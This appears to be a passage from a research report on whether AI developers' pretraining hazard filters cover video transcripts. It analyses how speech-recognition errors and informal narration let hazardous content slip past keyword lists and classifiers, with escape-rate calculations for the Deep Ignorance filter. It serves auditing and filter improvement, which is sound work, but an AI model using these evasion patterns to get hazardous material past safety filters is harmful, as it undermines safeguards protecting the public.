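Some developers build separate filters for transcripts, and the steps they describe mostly deal with faulty captions. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) gives a detailed example for French YouTube videos. The team kept only subtitles that contained capitals, lower-case letters and punctuation, to exclude automatic captions. They then compared the first 30 seconds of each video's subtitles with a speech recognizer's output and dropped the video if the two differed too much.

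They also deleted sound tags and credits such as "subtitled by", because they had noticed that Whisper sometimes outputs a subtitling credit when the audio is silent. They suspect it learned this from similar YouTube data. Someone filtering web pages would have no particular reason to check for this error.

None of these steps depends on the subject of the video. A lesson on a dangerous procedure with careful French subtitles would pass all of them and do better than a harmless lesson with automatic captions. The accuracy check also covers only the opening, so it can't catch a technical term that is mistranscribed ten minutes later.

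*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch corpus whose developers took English and Spanish transcripts from YouTube-Commons, removed duplicates and sound tags, and machine-translated the rest into Dutch. They processed web pages separately, including by checking licences and filtering by hand. If they added a hazard filter for the transcripts, they would have to decide whether to run it before or after translation. A filter run after translation would have to work in Dutch and handle translation errors as well as transcription errors.

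*LiveCC* (2025) describes filters for training a model on video and speech together. The team found that YouTube's captions were generally poor, with missing punctuation and frequent garbled characters. They discarded clips with speech slower than one word a second or faster than four. The agar lesson averages about two and a half words a second, which would pass, but a clip in which the technician mostly works in silence would not. The team also used a language model to estimate how much the speech depended on the visuals. A developer of a text-only model could use a similar score to find transcripts that make little sense without the video.

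These projects show that developers treat transcripts differently from web pages, at least when checking quality. An auditor who learns that a company "filters its transcripts" should therefore ask what the filters look for, because they may check for quality problems such as missing punctuation rather than for hazardous content.

### What commercial developers disclose

If a developer's statement about hazard filtering names transcripts, readers can tell whether they are filtered. If the statement refers to all pretraining data, readers can infer the answer but not confirm it, because that phrase should include any transcripts the developer uses. If it says only that the company filters harmful content, readers can't tell whether transcripts are filtered, since it specifies neither the sources nor the kind of harm.

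Reflection AI writes in its introduction that it filtered harmful content from the pretraining data of Beam, a model with publicly available weights. According to the safety chapter, the company removed duplicates, sexual content and some personal data, and it plans to add detection of individual harms. By this account, Beam's pretraining data did not go through a hazard filter of the kind O'Brien and colleagues built, though the introduction's wording could suggest that it did.

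The same chapter describes removing sensitive personal data across "all pretraining data", which implies that this particular filter covered any transcripts. It is unclear whether there were any. The company divides its 23.8 trillion training tokens into English web pages, other web pages, code, scientific and technical material, and "other". The last group is only 0.65 percent of the total, but that is 155 billion tokens, about 14 times the text in a million hours of video. Transcripts could also have come in with the web pages. The company removed subtitle files from its code data because it considered them noise there, but this doesn't show whether the rest of the corpus contained transcripts.

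The evidence for the largest developers is less direct. Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta as examples. Both know the field well, since Rathi works at Anthropic and Radford led the work on Whisper. But their one-sentence summary doesn't specify what each company removes or which kinds of text it checks. It is evidence that these companies filter some data, but it doesn't show whether they filter transcripts.

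OpenAI is the most important case because it reportedly transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube for GPT-4. The OpenAI documents that Rathi and Radford cite date from 2024 and 2025, after GPT-4's release in 2023, so a filter described in those documents may not have existed when OpenAI trained GPT-4. OpenAI could have applied the filter later if it reused the same transcripts, but showing that it did would require separate evidence.

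The paper by Rathi and Radford is evidence that Anthropic has researched pretraining filters, but it describes experiments on a public collection of web pages, not how the company trains Claude. Anthropic has confirmed using The Pile, which includes YouTube subtitles, but that confirmation didn't cover filtering for hazardous content. Together, these facts don't establish whether Anthropic filtered those subtitles.

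| Developer | Evidence about safety filtering | Did transcripts pass the same hazard filter as web pages? |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | Kandpal and colleagues list the filters for every source | Stated: neither went through one |
| Reflection AI | Its report describes removing sexual content and personal data | Implied: neither went through one, since detection of individual harms is a future plan |
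| OpenAI | Cited by Rathi and Radford as filtering for safety | Left open by their summary |
| Google | Cited by Rathi and Radford as filtering for safety | Left open by their summary |
| Meta | Cited by Rathi and Radford as filtering for safety | Left open by their summary |
| Anthropic | Research on filtering web pages | Left open: the research doesn't describe Claude's training data |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering training data is effective against some unwanted capabilities, but warns that whether a text is harmful can depend on its context. The effectiveness of filtering is a good reason for companies to use hazard filters, but it doesn't show whether a particular company has applied one to a particular source, so it can't fill the gaps in the table.

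### Two ways to read the silence

A company that reports a hazard filter without mentioning transcripts may have run one filter over all its text and seen no reason to list transcripts separately. A hazard classifier needs only text, so a developer can easily combine web pages, books and transcripts before filtering them. Kandpal and colleagues searched for duplicates this way, across all their sources at once.

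The company may instead have designed the filter for web pages and run it only on them. Developers often prepare each source separately. Reflection AI had different procedures for web pages, code and scanned documents, and the French and Dutch teams had special steps for transcripts. If a hazard filter is one of the steps for preparing web pages, a transcript from a speech recognizer never goes through it.

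In the main text of the Common Pile paper, Kandpal and colleagues describe using toxicity classifiers to reduce toxic content, without limiting this to certain sources. The appendix shows that they applied the classifiers to only 12 of the 29 sources, including transcripts. Someone who read only the main text could easily assume that the filter covered every source.

I think this makes the second reading a serious possibility for any company that publishes only a general statement, though not the more likely one. A company has stronger reasons to apply a hazard filter to every source than it does with a toxicity filter, because a single missed source could put back the knowledge removed from the others.

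A filter that covers all text may not protect equally against hazardous transcripts and hazardous web pages. Rathi and Radford tested on web pages to choose the score at which their classifier rejects a document, looking for the best balance between catching medical text and keeping everything else. The same cut-off could miss more, or wrongly remove more, on transcripts.

Length may also affect how well the filters work. The transcripts that survived filtering in the Common Pile are on average more than twice as long as the surviving web pages. If a 25-minute video contains one minute of dangerous instructions, a classifier that scores the whole transcript has to detect them among 24 minutes of other talk. Models can learn from such short passages. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They also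 found that filtering individual tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering whole documents, with less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. This suggests that checking long transcripts in smaller pieces could help, although they didn't test transcripts.

A company could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many documents from each source its hazard filter checked and how many it removed. These counts would show whether the filter was applied to transcripts at all. If the filter checked a million transcripts and removed none, an auditor would have good reason to test whether it can recognize hazardous content in transcribed speech.

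## How misrecognized words affect keyword lists and classifiers

Misrecognized words probably harm keyword lists more than classifiers. A list can find a term only if the transcript contains the listed spelling, while a classifier can often identify the subject from the surrounding words. In the best-documented hazard filter, which O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier is applied only to documents that the keyword list flags, so it cannot catch documents the list misses.

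Researchers have measured how transcription errors affect classifiers that detect insults, unsafe remarks, changes of topic and doctors' warmth, but none of these studies tested a filter for weapons knowledge. The effect on a keyword list is easier to estimate because it mostly requires arithmetic.

### A keyword list followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to stop a model from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They worked with "proxy" knowledge (harmless facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are closely related to the dangerous ones) rather than actual weapon instructions. WMDP-Bio, a public test of such knowledge, comes with 24,453 research papers on proxy topics and 66,360 on general biology.

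The team drew its keyword list from 15,231 of the proxy papers. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted scientific terms from each paper that seldom appear in general text. The same model then classified each term separately, and those relevant to biological risk were kept. To remove terms that were too common in general biology, the team kept only the 6,178 terms with at least 40 percent of their occurrences in the proxy papers.

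Many of the listed terms are ordinary laboratory vocabulary. The team published a random sample of 100, which includes "bioinformatics", "firefly luciferase" (an enzyme that makes fireflies glow), "Taq DNA polymerase" (an enzyme for copying DNA) and "Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium" (a nutrient liquid for growing cells). A harmless text can easily mention one of these, so the filter flags only documents with at least two listed terms. It flagged 8.42 percent of pretraining documents.

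In the two-stage version of the filter, flagged documents go to a classifier that the team made by training ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. ModernBERT can read up to 8,192 tokens at once, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and scores each chunk between 0 and 1. It removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. This cut-off removed about 5 percent of the documents from the last stage of training, while a cut-off of 0.5 removed about 2 percent.

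The list's main purpose is to save computing power. Searching for strings takes little computation, and the classifier then has to process less than a tenth of the corpus. Building the filter and running both stages took 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. But a document with fewer than two recognizable terms never reaches the classifier, so the classifier can't catch it even if it handles transcription errors perfectly.

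A developer could avoid this problem by sending every transcript straight to the classifier. The published figures imply that classifying the entire pretraining corpus would have taken about 2.6 percent of the training computation, assuming flagged documents are of average length. Transcripts are a small part of most known corpora, so classifying all of them would take far less computation.

### What the published recall covers

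On the broader of two test sets, the keyword list flagged 98.21 percent of the documents in the target category (its recall). Of all the documents it flagged, 44.02 percent belonged to that category (its precision), and the rest were harmless. These false positives are acceptable in a first stage because the classifier can clear them afterwards.

The high recall is weaker evidence about web pages than it seems, because the team took its web documents from those the keyword list had already flagged. In the narrower test set, the roughly 9,800 proxy documents were research papers and versions of them that a language model had rewritten as articles, exams and lecture transcripts. The list caught 98.02 percent of these. The broader set added about 1,000 proxy documents from the web, all of which the list was certain to catch. Including them raises the recall to 98.21 percent, exactly the published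 figure.

Precision fell from 58.28 to 44.02 percent because the harmless web documents in the broader set had also come from the flagged group. The test shows the list works very well on scientific papers and text derived from them, but it can't measure how many proxy documents on the web contain fewer than two listed terms.

All of this text was spelled correctly, apart from any typing errors in the web documents. A paper on cell culture spells "Dulbecco's" correctly, and a language model rewriting that paper almost certainly does too. The 98.21 percent recall was therefore measured on text without speech recognition errors.

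### A lesson with four listed terms

Suppose the school technician makes a second video, about growing animal cells, and mentions bioinformatics, firefly luciferase, Taq DNA polymerase and Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium. All four terms are on the keyword list, so the filter would send the script to the classifier, which should recognize it as harmless.

The transcript may contain fewer of the listed terms than the speaker used. If the recognizer writes "Dole Becko's modified eagle medium" for "Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium", a search for the full phrase finds nothing, although three of the four words are right. If it also writes "tack" for "Taq" and "Lucifer ace" for "luciferase", the only listed term left is "bioinformatics", and the filter passes the document without further checks. This lesson is harmless, but the same kind of errors could let through a lesson that the filter should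 remove.

The probability of this depends on two numbers. Let *k* be the number of different listed terms that the presenter says, and *p* the probability that any one of them appears correctly in the transcript at least once. Assume for now that the terms survive or fail independently. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability that exactly one survives is kp(1 − p)^(k−1), because any of the *k* terms could be the survivor while the other k − 1 fail. The document escapes in both cases:

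> probability of escape = (1 − p)^k + kp(1 − p)^(k−1)

If each of four terms independently has a 90 percent chance of being transcribed correctly, the chance that at most one is correct is 0.0001 + 4 × 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.4 percent. The table gives the result for other values.

| Listed terms spoken (*k*) | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 75% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 22% | 50% |
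| 4 | 0.4% | 8.4% | 31% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.01% | 1.1% |

About 0.7 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a recognizer correctly transcribes a rare word in a clear recording. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested three recognizers on 500 sentences from audiobooks. A recent version of Whisper missed 31.8 percent of the very rare words, those that occur less than about once in three million words of English. Another recognizer, OWSM, missed 32.9 percent of them but only 1.5 percent of common words. On a second set of recordings, with more names and numbers, OWSM missed two-thirds of the very rare words, though there were only 60.

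People read these sentences aloud, and the rare words weren't mainly laboratory terms. "Bioinformatics" is probably easier to recognize than "Dulbecco's", and a kitchen or workshop is noisier than an audiobook studio. Zhao and Van Hamme's results for unseen words on Flemish television also suggest 0.7 could be too generous for some videos.

The number of listed terms a speaker uses matters even more than the recognizer's quality. At *p* = 0.7, a talk with ten listed terms escapes the filter about one time in 7,000, while a demonstration with only two escapes about half the time. A researcher presenting a paper may well use ten or more, but someone demonstrating a single technique may name only two or three substances and spend the rest of the time explaining what to do with them.

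An auditor can't calculate recall for speech from the table without knowing how many listed terms hazardous lessons usually contain. The published recall figure doesn't provide this number, because a paper with two listed terms and a paper with fifty count equally as successes.

Escalating documents with only one listed term would cut the escape rate for two-term lessons from 51 to 9 percent at *p* = 0.7, but the classifier would have to process many more harmless documents.

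### Why the formula is usually too optimistic

The formula assumes that each term survives transcription independently of the others, but recognition errors tend to repeat. Borodin and colleagues found that all three of their recognizers missed the same 21.6 percent of very rare words. If the three had failed independently, they would all have missed only about 3 percent. Some of the overlap could come from unclear recordings, or from dialect spellings that every recognizer standardizes, such as "hisself", which becomes "himself". But an overlap this large suggests that some words are hard for any recognizer.

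Repeating a difficult word may therefore not make its correct spelling more likely to appear in the transcript. Suppose the technician says "Dulbecco's" eight times, and the recognizer has a 70 percent chance of getting it right each time. If the errors were independent, the correct spelling would almost certainly appear at least once, but if the recognizer transcribes the word the same way every time, the chance stays at 70 percent. Whisper can make repeated errors more likely when it uses its earlier output as context.

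Errors also cluster by video, since an unfamiliar accent or a distant microphone affects every term in it. If half of all videos are clear, with *p* = 0.95, and half are poor, with *p* = 0.45, the average is still 0.7. But the escape rate for lessons with four listed terms rises from 8 to 20 percent, with nearly all the escapes among the poor recordings. For lessons with only two terms, the escape rate falls slightly, from 51 to 45 percent, because both terms have to be transcribed correctly, and in a clear recording they usually are.

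A term can also fail to match when the recognizer has transcribed it correctly. The published sample includes "interleukin 1β", a protein that immune cells use as a signal, and "CD10+ B cells", a type of white blood cell. A presenter would say "interleukin one beta" and "CD ten positive B cells", and the transcript might contain exactly those words. O'Brien and colleagues describe their first stage as simple string lookups, which would miss these spellings unless the developer first converted the list and the transcript to a common form.

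Borodin and colleagues converted their texts before comparing them and treated spacing differences, such as "any thing" for "anything", as matches. So a plain string search of the same transcripts would miss somewhat more terms than one would expect from their figures.

The opposite error, in which a recognizer adds a listed term that nobody said, is probably less common, because recognizers tend to replace rare words with common ones and most listed terms are rare. Transcription errors should therefore lower a keyword list's recall without raising its false positive rate by much. An auditor who looked only at the number of wrongly flagged transcripts could easily miss the drop in recall.

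### Where classifiers tolerate errors

A classifier can do well on a very inaccurate transcript if the evidence it needs is spread over many words. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals*, studied recordings of doctor's visits in which an observer had rated three-minute segments for signals such as warmth, attentiveness and dominance. They used a classifier based on BERT, an earlier relative of ModernBERT, to predict 17 of these ratings from the words alone.

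The classifier was 90.6 percent accurate on human-typed transcripts and 90.1 percent accurate on Whisper's, even though Whisper's measured word error rate was 43 percent. The true word error rate was probably lower, because the typed transcripts left out details that could identify patients. The classifier did slightly better with Whisper on two measures that are more informative when a label is rare. One is the chance of ranking a random positive segment above a random negative one, which was 76 percent with Whisper and 74 percent with typed transcripts.

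The results varied so much between tests that these small gains may be due to chance. Still, the errors did little harm. A friendly doctor is likely to show warmth in dozens of phrases, so misrecognizing some of them makes little difference.

*Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) notes that researchers have known since the early 1990s that programs can identify the topic of speech despite high word error rates. In a lesson on growing cells, words such as "dish", "sterile", "grow" and "incubator" can still identify the subject if "Dulbecco's" is transcribed wrongly. But a hazard filter has the harder task of separating dangerous microbiology from ordinary microbiology, and it may need the specialist terms to do so.

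Toxicity classifiers also lost little accuracy in the most direct test of transcription errors. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, used 1,954 English and Spanish recordings from MuTOX, a collection for studying toxic speech. Annotators compared each recording with its automatic transcript and corrected the 21 percent that contained errors.

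The team compared four classifiers. ETOX is a list of toxic words, and Detoxify is a neural network trained on online comments. The other two were trained on both speech and text, but one judged recordings from the transcript alone, while the other also used the sound. Correcting the transcripts raised the transcript-based systems' overall scores only marginally and barely changed how often they wrongly flagged harmless remarks about groups such as women or Muslims. The team concluded that improving the classifiers would reduce this bias more than improving the transcripts.

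Even the word list gained little from correcting the transcripts, but correction had limited room to help because 79 percent of them were already right. The MuTOX result is also good evidence only about everyday offensive language. Insults and swear words are fairly common in speech, so a recognizer has had plenty of examples to learn from. It has had far fewer examples of technical terms like "Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium", so a list of biological terms may be less robust to recognition errors.

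### Where a few words carry the meaning

Transcription errors do more damage when a task's answer depends on particular words. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*. They turned written transcripts of meetings, interviews and court hearings into synthetic speech, added echo and five levels of office noise, and transcribed the results with Whisper. Including the original text and a version without added noise, they had seven versions of each conversation, with word error rates from zero to about 90 percent.

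Four language models then performed three tasks on each version. The researchers defined the tolerated error rate as the point at which a model first scored significantly lower than it did on the correct text. They also repaired one type of word at a time, such as nouns, verbs or named entities (mainly names of people, places and organizations), and measured how much each repair helped.

| Task | Test items | Error rate tolerated | Most effective repair |
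|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing meetings | 281 summaries | 7–30% | Named entities for three models, nouns for one |
| Answering questions about interviews and court cases | 2,083 questions | 3–34%, depending on the model and scoring method | Named entities for all four models |
| Labelling remarks as statements, questions and so on | 1,200 remarks | 44–71% | Named entities for one model, other words for three |

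The high tolerance in the last row is misleading. The models labelled remarks poorly even with perfect text, so they had little accuracy to lose. The low figures for questions may partly reflect the larger number of test items, which makes a small drop easier to detect. The tolerated rates are therefore not safe limits for a hazard filter.

The repair experiment by Shapira and colleagues is more relevant. They divided each relative gain in a model's score by the square root of the reduction in word error rate, so a repair scored well if it raised the model's score a lot while changing few words. When GPT-4o-mini answered questions, repairing named entities scored 0.311, against 0.090 for verbs and 0.071 for adverbs. This makes sense because a question about who said something can't be answered if the name is wrong.

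Most laboratory terms are not named entities, but like names, they are often rare, and a sentence may not make sense without them. *Continuously Learning New Words in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) describes the same problem in lectures, where new terms carry much of the information. A hazard classifier that relies on such terms would probably respond to recognition errors more like the question-answering models than like the classifier of doctors' warmth.

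Results from YouTube fall between these extremes. In *Reading Between the Waves*, Freisinger, Seeberger and colleagues (2026) trained models to find where a video changes topic, using 19,299 English videos that included lectures, podcasts and news. On the original transcripts, a text-only model scored 48.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Its score fell by 4.1 points on transcripts from Whisper large-v3, which had a word error rate of 19.6 percent, and by 12.8 points on transcripts from a simpler recognizer with an error rate of 38.1 percent.

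The study tested how well a model finds where a topic changes, which is a different task from deciding whether the topic is dangerous. Still, it shows that doubling the recognizer's error rate can triple the loss of accuracy, which gives developers a reason to choose a good recognizer. With the poorer recognizer, a version of the model that also used the audio lost less than half as much accuracy, but developers can't use that version if they keep only the text.

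### A harmful-content test with very few errors

The most worrying result comes from a test with nearly perfect transcripts. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) made 24,000 unsafe versions of 100 harmless synthetic conversations by replacing one turn in each version with an unsafe one. They varied which turn they replaced and used five levels of severity and eight categories of content, including violence, deception and danger. Language models then gave each conversation a safety score between 0 and 1.

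The researchers measured how far the average score fell when a conversation contained an unsafe turn, using the severity level at which the fall was smallest. With the correct text, a Llama model's score fell by 0.457. With a transcript from a large version of Whisper, it fell by only 0.282, so the model lost more than a third of its sensitivity even though Whisper got fewer than 2 percent of the words in the unsafe turns wrong.

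Ivry and Watanabe suggest that only a few words in each conversation indicate danger, so a small number of errors can remove most of the evidence. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation, because the Llama model did about as well, at 0.288, with transcripts from a smaller version of Whisper that made more than twice as many errors. The researchers also mention that transcription may have changed the turn structure, but they didn't test which change caused the loss.

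Results differed for other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sensitivity, working from text alone, was already low and fell from 0.08 to 0.015. MiniCPM's improved from −0.13 to 0.23 with Whisper's transcripts. A developer therefore can't assume that the Llama result applies to its own classifier, or that a low word error rate makes testing unnecessary.

*From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026), a study of moderation on a video and live-streaming platform, compares versions of a model that had the same design and training budget but spent different shares of their training on speech recognition. Better recognition could make a version worse at moderation. The study similarly concludes that word error rate alone can't show which version is best for moderation.

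### What this means for the second stage

The *Deep Ignorance* classifier's low cut-off of 0.0105 should make it less vulnerable to transcription errors. If a misrecognized term lowers a document's score from 0.9 to 0.1, the filter still removes the document, whereas a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would keep it. A loss of sensitivity like the one in the Llama test matters only if it pushes scores below the cut-off, and nobody has published the scores that this classifier gives to transcripts.

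The effect of recognition errors also depends on how much hazardous speech a video contains. A 25-minute lesson on one procedure refers to its subject in many ways, so the classifier should have enough evidence even if several terms are misrecognized. Detecting a one-minute passage in a long video about something else might depend on three or four words.

Splitting documents into chunks would not help much with such a passage. At the Common Pile's rate of tokens per minute, a 25-minute video has about 4,750 tokens, which fit in a single chunk, so the classifier would process the whole transcript at once.

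Training a classifier on clean text may make it more sensitive to transcription errors than it needs to be. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) describes models that identify a speaker from a transcript. The number of errors had surprisingly little effect on them, but models trained on correct transcripts did poorly on automatic ones, so unfamiliar text reduced performance more than the errors themselves did.

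## How informal speech affects classifiers trained on written text

A classifier trained on written text can fail to recognize its target topic even in a perfect transcript, because people describe a task differently when they talk through it. Experiments have produced different estimates of how much accuracy falls. Aßenmacher, Sauter and Heumann (2023), in *Classifying multilingual party manifestos*, trained a topic classifier on party manifestos and found it nearly 14 percentage points less accurate on parliamentary speeches than on manifestos. Wöllmer, Weninger and colleagues, in *YouTube Movie Reviews*, found that a classifier trained on written film reviews did almost as well on video reviews as one trained on speech. Neither experiment involved instructional video or a hazard filter.

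### One step, written and spoken

The methods section of a paper might describe pouring agar like this:

> We cooled the nutrient agar to 50 °C and dispensed 20 mL into each sterile 90 mm Petri dish. The plates stood at room temperature until the agar had set.

The school technician, doing the same thing on camera, might say:

> OK, so, um, this stuff's been cooling for a bit. You want it about this warm, and then just tip it in, like so, about that much. Oh, and the lid first, I should've said. Don't take it right off, just, just tilt it. Then leave them till they've gone firm.

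The spoken version has no "agar", no "Petri dish" and no numbers. A simple filter for laboratory methods might start at −3, add 2 for "agar", 1.5 for "Petri dish" and 1 for "sterile", and convert the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). The written version contains all three terms, so it totals 1.5 and scores 0.82, while the spoken version contains none of them, stays at −3 and scores 0.05.

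A neural classifier such as ModernBERT also uses context, so it might recognize "tip it in" and "gone firm" as parts of a procedure. But it can do this only if it learned to connect such phrases with the subject during training, and scientific papers seldom contain them.

| Difference | In the example | Effect on a classifier | Effect on a model that learns from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday names | "this stuff" | Removes the most distinctive terms | Small, if the presenter names the material elsewhere |
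| Pointing words | "like so" | Removes the description of the action | The detail is missing |
| Quantities shown on screen | "about this warm", "about that much" | Removes numbers and units | The temperature and volume are missing |
| Fillers and repetition | "um", "just, just" | Probably small | Small |
| Steps out of order | The lid, mentioned after the pouring | Probably small | The model has to work out the order |

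Pointing words and missing quantities make a passage harder to detect, but they also make it less useful. Someone with only the technician's words couldn't pour a plate. If a filter missed a passage like this, a model would learn little from it beyond details such as tilting the lid.

Everyday names are more worrying because they can lower the score without removing the instructions. If the technician says "agar" once at the start and "this stuff" from then on, a reader can connect the two, and a language model may be able to as well. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, about eleven minutes of talk at the Common Pile's rate, so most of the agar lesson would fit in one sequence.

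A model could also fill in a missing temperature from a written protocol, if the filter has left one in the corpus.

There is some evidence that speech on camera carries less information in its words than writing does. In *Sentiment Analysis of Online Spoken Reviews*, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea trained separate classifiers on hand-typed transcripts of video reviews and on written reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. For books, the classifier was 75 percent accurate on speech and 84 percent on writing. They suggest that people on camera express part of their opinion through gestures and intonation. For mobile phones, however, the figures were 73 and 71 percent, so the gap doesn't appear for every subject. The samples were small, with 236 book reviews and 142 phone reviews of each kind.

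### Lectures written by a language model

O'Brien and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Their expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, and they warned that a classifier trained on these might perform poorly on lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They therefore had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. (An appendix lists the larger Llama 3.3 70B instead.) They made three rewrites of every proxy paper and also rewrote a sample of the general biology papers. They kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the classifier was never tested on a rewrite of a paper it had been trained on.

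| Training documents | Proxy knowledge | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labelled documents | 15,231 | 59,041 | 74,272 |
| Rewrites by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 | 64,376 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 | 59,536 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 198,184 |

These counts and the keyword list's published test results combine the three formats, so neither includes a separate figure for lectures. If the formats were equally common, the training set had about 21,500 lectures, or 11 percent of the total.

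The table also shows that proxy documents make up 71 percent of the rewrites but only 34 percent of the whole training set. The classifier could therefore have learned to treat a lecturing style as weak evidence of proxy knowledge. This would help it catch hazardous talks but also make it more likely to flag a harmless biology lesson.

The lecture prompt required the model to act as a professor turning a dense scientific document into an engaging graduate-level lecture. The lecture had to be conversational but scholarly, explain difficult concepts, and include rhetorical questions, real-world examples, clear transitions, emphasis markers, and hints of slides and other visuals. It also had to keep all the technical terms, numerical data and statistical findings.

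That last instruction makes the generated lectures very different from the technician's narration, which leaves out those terms and numbers. The prompt also didn't include instructions to add hesitations, false starts or steps out of order. A generated lecture may refer to a slide, but the model was given only the text of a paper, so it had no picture that could replace part of the explanation. The lectures probably resemble a professor reading from a script, and training on them should prepare a classifier better for university lectures than for bench demonstrations.

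The labelled web documents were more varied, and some may have been real transcripts. But the keyword list had flagged all of them, so the classifier could not learn from them to recognize proxy knowledge expressed entirely in everyday words.

Unfamiliar text can also raise a classifier's score. In random samples of what the two-stage filter removed, the team judged most Stack Exchange documents to be likely false positives. One of the two published examples is a question about protecting a desktop program's code from reverse engineering. Informal speech may likewise increase false positives as well as lower recall.

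### What happens when classifiers move from writing to speech

Aßenmacher and colleagues trained BERT on about 92,000 statements from party manifestos in seven English-speaking countries to sort each statement into one of eight categories, such as "economy" or "external relations". The model was 69.8 percent accurate on manifesto statements it hadn't seen, but only 56.1 percent accurate on 4,165 speeches from New Zealand's parliament. Its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points when the new text was manifestos from later years.

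A simpler classifier based on word counts also lost about 13.5 points on the speeches. BERT was more accurate on both kinds of text, but its drop on the speeches was no smaller.

Speaking style can't account for the whole loss, because the subjects differed too. About 57 percent of the manifesto statements concerned the economy or welfare and quality of life, while the most common category in the speeches was the political system. The speeches also came from the official parliamentary record, and such records usually leave out hesitations and false starts. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of a new setting, a different mix of subjects and speech that is more formal than most narration.

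Training on a few spoken examples can make a classifier more accurate on speech than training on many written ones. In *Topic Classification for Political Texts with Pretrained Language Models*, Wang trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on part of the same collection of speeches. With 2,915 labelled speeches, it reached 63.1 percent accuracy on the eight categories. An older type of classifier trained on 115,420 written statements reached 51.5 percent, which RoBERTa exceeded with only 300 speeches. Part of this advantage comes from the better model, since BERT had reached 56.1 percent after training on manifestos alone.

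The benefit largely disappeared for topics with few or no spoken examples. Only ten of the 4,165 speeches, for example, were about underprivileged minority groups. Developers of hazard filters would probably face the same difficulty, because hazardous lessons are rare.

The loss was much smaller in the film-review experiment. Wöllmer and colleagues trained a classifier on 102,622 written reviews, which averaged 24 words, and tested it on hand-made transcripts of 343 video reviews, which were far longer and more colloquial. Using short phrases as clues, it was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 73.0 percent for a classifier trained on other video reviews. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a difference of less than about six percentage points could be due to chance.

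A version that used only single words was 67.4 percent accurate after training on written reviews and 72.1 percent after training on speech. But the overall figures hide a larger change:

| Training text | Positive reviews found | Negative reviews found |
|---|---|---|
| Video reviews | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Written reviews | 55.6% | 81.5% |

The classifier trained on writing had become less likely to label a review positive. If a hazard filter similarly became less likely to label a transcript hazardous, it would miss more hazardous transcripts and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. Its overall accuracy could still be very high, because nearly all transcripts are harmless.

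Choosing the cut-off on spoken examples can correct some of the errors that classifiers trained on writing make on speech. Bell and colleagues did this when they compared toxicity classifiers, setting each cut-off separately for English and Spanish. With those cut-offs, Detoxify, the one trained only on writing, wrongly flagged none of the recordings that annotators had found too ambiguous to label. The transcript-only classifier trained partly on speech wrongly flagged some of them. So a classifier trained on writing doesn't always produce more false positives on speech than one trained partly on speech.

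### Fillers, corrections and everyday wording

*What BERT Based Language Models Learn in Spoken Transcripts* (2021) lists four features that distinguish spontaneous speech from writing: filler words, repetitions, false starts and phrases such as "I mean". Most of these seem to do little harm to a classifier's performance.

In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) tested models that identify what a customer wants from requests such as "I want to go to Cambridge". They inserted hesitations, repeated words, false starts and self-corrections into written requests. BERT's score fell from 93.4 to 86.0, on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall.

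The researchers then removed one kind of interruption at a time. Removing self-corrections such as "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge" raised the score by 5.1 points, and removing "um" and "uh" raised it by 2.1. Removing repeated words or false starts made almost no difference. Self-corrections lowered the score most because they put a wrong answer in the sentence. A hazard filter only has to recognize the topic, so "fifteen, sorry, fifty degrees" should hardly affect it, although a model trained on the text could learn the wrong number.

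Extra training on altered requests raised BERT's score on the interrupted requests to 92.7. The same training helped much less on real speech, raising BERT's score from 65.2 to 69.1 on 240 recorded requests transcribed by a speech recognizer.

BERT's mistakes on the real requests help to explain why. Of the 48 it made before the extra training, 21 involved varied phrasing and 14 involved features of speech such as interruptions, though some mistakes had more than one cause. The extra training reduced the mistakes involving features of speech to 11, but those involving phrasing only to 20. This suggests that, for instructional video, everyday wording is a harder problem than hesitation, and that adding "um" to written examples would do little to prepare a classifier for real narration.

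Fillers can be useful when a task depends on how someone speaks. Dinkar, Colombo and colleagues (2020), in *The importance of fillers for text representations of speech transcripts*, studied film-review videos in which "um" and "uh" made up about 4 percent of the speech. Keeping them helped BERT predict how positive and how confident a speaker seemed, but not how persuasive. A procedure is equally dangerous whether or not the presenter sounds confident, so a hazard filter probably gains little from fillers.

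### A few relevant minutes in an hour of talk

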